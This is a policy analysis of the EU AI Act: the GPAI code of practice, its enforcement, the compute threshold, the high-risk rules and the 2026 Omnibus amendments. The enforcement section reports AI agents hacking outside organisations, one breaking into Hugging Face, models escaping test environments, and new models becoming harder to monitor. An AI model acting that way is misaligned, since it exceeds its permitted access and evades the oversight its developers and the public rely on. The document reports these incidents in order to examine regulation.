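Benifei tried to influence the code from the start. ANSA (2024) reported that in July 2024 he and other members asked the AI Office to open its work to civil society, academia and businesses. In February 2025 he told a committee that he still had "serious concerns" about the transparency of training data, according to Agence Europe's *Second version of AI Code of Practice struggles to align*.

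The third draft, in March 2025, led to open conflict. Meyer (2025) compared the three versions in *Don’t water down Europe’s AI rules to please Trump, EU lawmakers warn*. The first treated large-scale disinformation as a systemic risk, and the second still covered large-scale manipulation, such as election interference, that threatened democratic values. Both included large-scale discrimination. The third moved risks to democracy and fundamental rights to a list that providers could choose to consider.

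Eight of the Act's negotiators protested to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology. In the *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), they wrote that making these assessments voluntary "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement" and called it "dangerous, undemocratic" to narrow an agreed law through a code. Benifei signed first. The other signatories were Voss and Deirdre Clune of the EPP, Vitanov, Hahn, Van Sparrentak, Lagodinsky and Artigas, who had negotiated for the Council. Van Sparrentak also called the change "unbelievable" on social media, according to DutchNews.nl's *MEPs warn Brussels on watering down AI risk regulations* (2025).

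Tudorache did not sign. He had left Parliament by then, but so had Clune and Vitanov, who signed as former members. The missing signature alone doesn't show that he disagreed.

The letter is good evidence of what the negotiators meant, since its signatories came from both sides of the negotiations and from four political groups. Their reading of the text is a little less certain. The Act's definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights, as they pointed out, but it also limits systemic risk to dangers "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a沒 phrase they did not quote. A drafter could reasonably argue that discrimination is not specific to the most capable models, because weak ones discriminate too. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) calls it confusing that the definition is separate from the article that sets out which models qualify.

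Benifei suspected that politics had played a part. He told Meyer that the United States was exerting pressure, but that it would be naive to think concessions could satisfy the Trump administration, "because it would never be enough". After meeting the AI Office's experts, he was hopeful they would reverse the change.

They did so in part. The final code came out in July 2025, two months after the legal deadline. Signatories must always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). Risks to fundamental rights are not among the four, but signatories must consider them when they look for other risks.

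Benifei and the Irish liberal Michael McNamara, who co-chaired Parliament's working group on the Act, welcomed the final code of practice as a compromise. They urged every provider to sign and acknowledged that lobbying and geopolitics had shaped the drafting, according to CADE's *European Parliament working group welcomes GPAI Code of Practice finalisation*. Agence Europe's *AI Code of Practice* reported that they saw the code as a "first level of protection" but worried about its implementation.

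Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral signed the code, according to Soares. Elon Musk's xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not penalise violations during the first year. Providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The postponement of other parts of the Act does not directly affect the powers over general-purpose models, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explained while the amending law was still being negotiated.

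Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information and access to models, order a provider to reduce risks, and have a model withdrawn from the market. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the European Commission says technical dialogue with the companies is still the "first tool of choice". Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with additional questions for providers of models with systemic risk.

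The AI Office has a small staff for its task. A Commission official told Soares that it had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has proposed adding 38 more employees, subject to the 2027 budget.

The first hard case came in July 2026, days before the new powers began, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post, and he called on the AI Office to use its powers more actively (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai).

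By October the Commission was looking into incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents had hacked outside organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the Act covers models that escape from a test environment. The Act generally exempts research, testing and development before a product reaches the market, so it may not cover a model that causes damage before its release. That is a serious weakness in the "first answer" Tudorache described, because a developer's own tests are one of the likelier places for a powerful new model to get out of control.

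In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). An open letter that Uuk summarises urged EU leaders to follow such questions with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

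### The threshold and the models of 2026

When the negotiators set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations, only a handful of models exceeded it. OpenAI's GPT-4 was trained with about twice that amount. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had identified 33 models above the threshold, including xAI's Grok-3, at about 46 times the threshold. In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast between 103 and 306 such models by the end of 2028.

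The leading models still exceed the 10²⁵ threshold, but a model just above it can now be far from the frontier and still be presumed to have high-impact capabilities. The Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, so the legal standard rises with each new generation, while the threshold has stayed the same since 2023.

Compute is also a poor guide to some risks. *Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the threshold excludes the computation a model uses when it runs, even though models can give better answers by working on a problem for longer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that regulators rely on figures developers report themselves.

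The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, without reopening the law, but it is not required to do so on a fixed schedule. France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies, according to *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025). Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, Bertuzzi (2026) expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months and noted that the Commission had not committed to an update. The original threshold was still in force in September 2026.

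Raising the threshold to 10²⁶, as some experts have proposed, would sharply shrink the upper tier. Of the models for which Epoch AI gave a numerical estimate in 2025, only Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 exceeded that level. GPT-4.5 and both Mistral models would have left the tier unless the Commission designated them individually.

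## High-risk uses, workers and innovation: the claim of balance and the amendments of 2026

Tudorache's answer of "absolutely, yes" on the Act's balance, safeguards and readiness for the future depends largely on the rules for high-risk systems, which take up more of the Act than any other subject. No company had yet had to follow those rules when Parliament voted to postpone them in June 2026.

### How the high-risk rules work

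The Act treats an AI system as high-risk because of either the product it belongs to or the way it is used. The first group covers AI in goods that already need an outside safety inspection before sale, such as many medical devices and lifts. The second covers sensitive uses listed in Annex III, in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Parliament had added social media recommender systems to the list, but the negotiators removed them.

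A provider (the company that develops a system) can classify a system covered by Annex III as not high-risk if the system only performs a narrow procedural or preparatory task, or improves work that a person has already finished. This exemption never applies to systems that profile people. Software that converts job applications into a common format might therefore be exempt, while software that ranks the applicants would not.

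Providers have most of the duties. They must provide for logs and human oversight, examine their training data for bias, document how the system works, and make it accurate and secure. For most Annex III uses, they check their own compliance without an outside inspector. Deployers, the organisations that use the system, must follow the provider's instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, and keep the logs for at least six months.

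Benifei told the plenary that these checks would stop AI that systematically discriminates against women or non-white people when it selects CVs. The rules on data are meant to do this, but a provider can follow them and still miss a bias, and in most cases nobody outside the company will have checked the system before it goes on sale.

### What Parliament added

According to the European Parliament's record of the debate, Benifei said Parliament had wanted the fundamental rights impact assessment so that organisations using AI would do their part to reduce risks. Article 27 requires deployers to carry out the assessment before they first use a system and to send the results to the market surveillance authority. They must describe how and how often they will use the system, which groups it could affect, what harm those groups could suffer, who will oversee the system and what will happen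 if something goes wrong.

The duty applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. A bank therefore has to assess software that scores borrowers but not software that screens job applicants. Parliament's mandate would have extended the duty to nearly every high-risk use outside critical infrastructure. The Act also leaves out Parliament's requirements that deployers seek the views of the people affected and not use a system if they cannot find a way to reduce its risks.

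Benifei promised the plenary that employers using AI would always have to inform workers and involve unions. The Act only requires employers to tell the affected workers and their representatives before using a *high-risk* system, and existing European and national rules determine how they do so. The mandate had also required employers to consult the representatives with a view to reaching an agreement. Unions may still have a say, but only if other laws give them one.

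Benifei also wrongly told Baccini that the classification of workplace AI as high-risk was among the things "not in the original text". The Commission's 2021 proposal already listed software for recruiting, promoting, dismissing and monitoring staff as high-risk. Parliament can take credit for the duty to inform workers and, in large part, for the ban on emotion recognition at work, which he named in the same answer.

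His third example was the regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which a company develops and tests a system under a plan agreed with the authorities. The Commission had proposed making sandboxes optional, and Parliament got the member states to accept that each must have at least one. Small firms have priority and normally pay nothing. If a company follows the plan and the authority's guidance in good faith, it cannot be fined for breaking the Act, though it remains liable for any harm to others.

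Benifei overstated what a sandbox allows when he said that newcomers could enter the market "without immediately having to comply with all the rules". Sandboxes are mainly for use before a product goes on sale. They can make compliance cheaper and less frightening for a start-up, but once the product is on the market it has to meet the same requirements as its competitors.

### Can the law keep up?

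Tudorache was counting on technology-neutral duties and an open list of high-risk uses to keep the law current. The neutral wording does help, because a requirement that a person be able to oversee a system applies equally to a simple scoring formula and a language model. But it also leaves engineers unsure how much oversight is enough, and companies have to wait for technical standards that specify this.

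The list is less flexible than his argument suggests. Article 7 lets the Commission add a use without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas, and only if the use is at least as risky as those already listed. A chatbot sold as a companion to lonely people fits none of the eight. The Union has to repeat the full legislative procedure to cover a new area or to ban something.

### Unfinished business

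Neither man thought the Act was enough on its own. Benifei also wanted a directive on AI in the workplace. He said it could bring stricter duties to involve employers' and workers' organisations in bargaining, to give them a say in safety, and to make training compulsory. He told Baccini that a regulation could not cover all of this because the EU lacks full powers over labour matters. A directive sets goals and leaves each country to write its own law, which suits countries with very different systems of collective bargaining. The proposal also implies that the Act left workers with fewer rights than he wanted.

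In his closing speech he also called for a completed capital markets union, joint investment in research and shared access to Europe's supercomputers. He complained that Giorgia Meloni's government in Italy had announced many laws and committees on AI without allocating funds to develop it. He suggested to Baccini that companies be paid to comply before the rules became compulsory.

Tudorache told the plenary that the EU should connect its AI Office with the equivalent bodies in the United States and Britain in a "strategic triangle", and should use its full diplomatic influence to export its rules. He also said that making the Union's new digital laws work together would be "the test of our lifetime".

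### The objections of 2024

Axel Voss of the EPP doubted that the Act suited Europe. He told the plenary that it would be right for a leading AI nation, which the EU is not, and warned that the Union must not become the world's parking-ticket office. His group considered the Act sensible only if further measures followed. He wanted the AI Office to clarify the Act's unclear wording. He also wanted guidelines as soon as possible, fewer overlaps with other laws and a great deal of help for small and medium-sized companies.

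Svenja Hahn's criticism was harder for Tudorache to dismiss, because she had negotiated for his political group. She welcomed the sandboxes and the clear division of responsibilities between companies, but said that big tech could bear the remaining bureaucracy and ambiguities more easily than small firms could. A start-up that can't pay lawyers to interpret a vague duty, as a large company can, may decide not to make the product.

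Benifei said there was "no doubt" that the sandboxes would contain the costs for start-ups, and the Act also gives small firms lower maximum fines and simpler paperwork. These concessions reduce the burden but do little about the ambiguity, since simpler paperwork is of limited help to a firm that does not know what a rule requires.

### Tudorache's defence in May 2026

Two years later Tudorache, by then a diplomatic adviser within the Commission, was still answering the same objection. Burcă reported his online discussion with young people in *Dragoș Tudorache tells young people that artificial intelligence should be viewed with optimism*. He first said that companies had trained recruitment software on records that reflected old prejudices about sex and ethnicity, and that the algorithms amplified those prejudices. He then asked his listeners to imagine a bank whose algorithm charges them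 more interest than their neighbour because of some quirk in the data.

He offered two arguments for dealing with such risks by law. In one, he recalled that ten or fifteen years earlier, when terrorist propaganda was spreading online, the EU asked social media platforms to accept a voluntary code of conduct. All of them agreed and "made beautiful promises", he said, but a decade later they were still not doing enough. This is a fair reason to distrust self-regulation, but it does not show that the Act's particular duties are right.

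He also argued that strict rules have not stopped innovation in cars, aircraft or medicines. People board planes and drive at over 100 kilometres an hour because they trust the rules that manufacturers must follow. The comparison is a reply to the claim that any regulation kills innovation, but Voss and Hahn had instead complained that the rules were unclear. Makers of high-risk AI were still waiting for precise standards like those carmakers use to test brakes.

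Tudorache also said that people in Europe should feel safer than Americans, because algorithms reach the European market with "certain guarantees" in every sector and anyone harmed by one can challenge it. However, most AI systems are not high-risk and come with few or no guarantees. The guarantees for high-risk systems had not begun to apply, and Tudorache did not mention that, about two weeks before the discussion appeared, Parliament and the Council had agreed to postpone them.

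### The Digital Omnibus on AI

The Commission proposed the amending law on 19 November 2025 as part of a wider package to simplify EU rules. The European Parliament reports that it adopted its position in March 2026 by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions. Parliament and the Council reached a deal in early May. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives 27 July as the date the law took effect, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

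| | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| At least one sandbox in each member state | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Machine-readable marks on content from generators already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The European Parliament said after the final vote that the delay was meant to give time for the necessary standards and support measures. This supports Voss's position, since he had asked for both in 2024. The delay also means that all three of Benifei's examples are still to come. The impact assessment and the duty to inform workers are high-risk rules, so they will start in December 2027, almost four years after the trilogue, and their ability to protect anyone is still untested.

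The high-risk rules generally do not cover a system sold before they start to apply, unless its maker later changes the design significantly. The sixteen-month delay will therefore leave more hiring and credit software outside these rules, some of it perhaps permanently. Until the rules apply, compliance is voluntary, an arrangement Tudorache said had failed with social media. Breton told the plenary in 2024 that more than 350 organisations had already joined a pact to apply the main provisions early.

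The simplifications are more modest. Some of the relief given to small and medium-sized firms now extends to somewhat larger companies. AI that only assists a user or improves a product's performance no longer counts automatically as a safety component, provided its failure would not endanger anyone. The European Parliament's official summary, *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, adds that companies will have to enter less information in the EU database and that the AI Office may run a sandbox for the whole Union.

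One change may even help address the discrimination Benifei had in mind. Developers of systems at any risk level are now allowed to process personal data where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. They would find it difficult to discover that a hiring tool disadvantages a group without knowing which applicants belong to that group.

### Machinery

Industry won its clearest exemption for machinery. Annex I of the Act divides product laws into two sections, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains that the amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products in Section A, but they apply to those in Section B only when the Commission writes them into the law for that product. Cars and aircraft, Tudorache's favourite examples of successful regulation, were in Section B from the start, so the Act mostly leaves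 them to their own safety laws.

Ståhl and Romani (2026), in *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers*, object on behalf of European trade unions. They describe a forklift whose AI fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind boxes, so the emergency brake does not engage. No record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault. The Commission has until August 2028 to add safeguards for such machines, and Ståhl and Romani call the time until then a limbo. Manufacturers can follow the Act's technical standards in the meantime, but standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee.

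The gap is smaller than it sounds, because the Act's rules for machines would not have applied before August 2027 anyway, and general machinery safety law continues to apply. Its size will depend largely on what the Commission writes. For other products, such as toys, lifts and medical devices, the Council settled for a milder solution, a mechanism that lets the Commission limit the Act's application where a sector's own law already has similar requirements for AI (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

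### The ban on "nudifier" apps

The amending law also made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or that depict an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity without consent. Providers may not put such a system on the market unless it has adequate technical safeguards against producing this material, and nobody may use one to produce it. Michael McNamara, who led the work for the civil liberties committee, said that such apps overwhelmingly harm women and that he was proud Parliament had fought for the ban.

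The ban is mixed evidence for Tudorache's claim that the law can keep up with technology. Lawmakers had not foreseen the problem well enough to prohibit it in the original Act, and the Commission had no power to add a ban by itself. But the new prohibition fit easily into the Act's structure, and Parliament and the Council agreed on it within months.

### Too much or too little

Arba Kokalari of the EPP and McNamara, a liberal like Tudorache, steered the amendments through Parliament but described them differently. Kokalari told entrepreneurs that "we are pressing the pause button on the AI Act", while McNamara said the aim was legal certainty, with the Act's structure preserved. National Law Review warned companies not to mistake the law for a broad pause. McNamara's description fits the text better, since the tiers of risk and most of the duties survive. But Parliament had to adjust the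 balance before the main rules took effect, so it was less secure than the answer "absolutely, yes" suggested.

Some critics thought the adjustment did not go far enough. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and the changes "more cosmetic than real". In Raposo's view, the EU has only gained time. Companies will indeed face largely the same duties in December 2027, so the delay helps them only if the standards are ready by then. By contrast, Köver (2026), in *EU-Parlament und Rat einigen sich auf gelockerte Pflichten für die Industrie*, described the deal as weakening the law for industry's benefit.

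Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions. Most of the abstentions came from the right. Piotr Müller of the conservative ECR group had said his colleagues would abstain because the law did too little to simplify the rules, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The far-right Patriots for Europe had first tried to have the deal rejected, but lost by 468 votes to 135. The Left supplied 31 of the 57 votes against the final text.

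The groups that had negotiated the original Act mostly accepted the changes. HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* records that Tudorache's former group, Renew, voted 57 to 0 in favour with 11 abstentions, the Greens 35 to 2 with 9, and Benifei's Social Democrats 114 to 4 with 11. These totals do not show how Benifei himself voted. The French Socialists in his group largely abstained, as Szczepanski (2026) reported in *AI Omnibus*.
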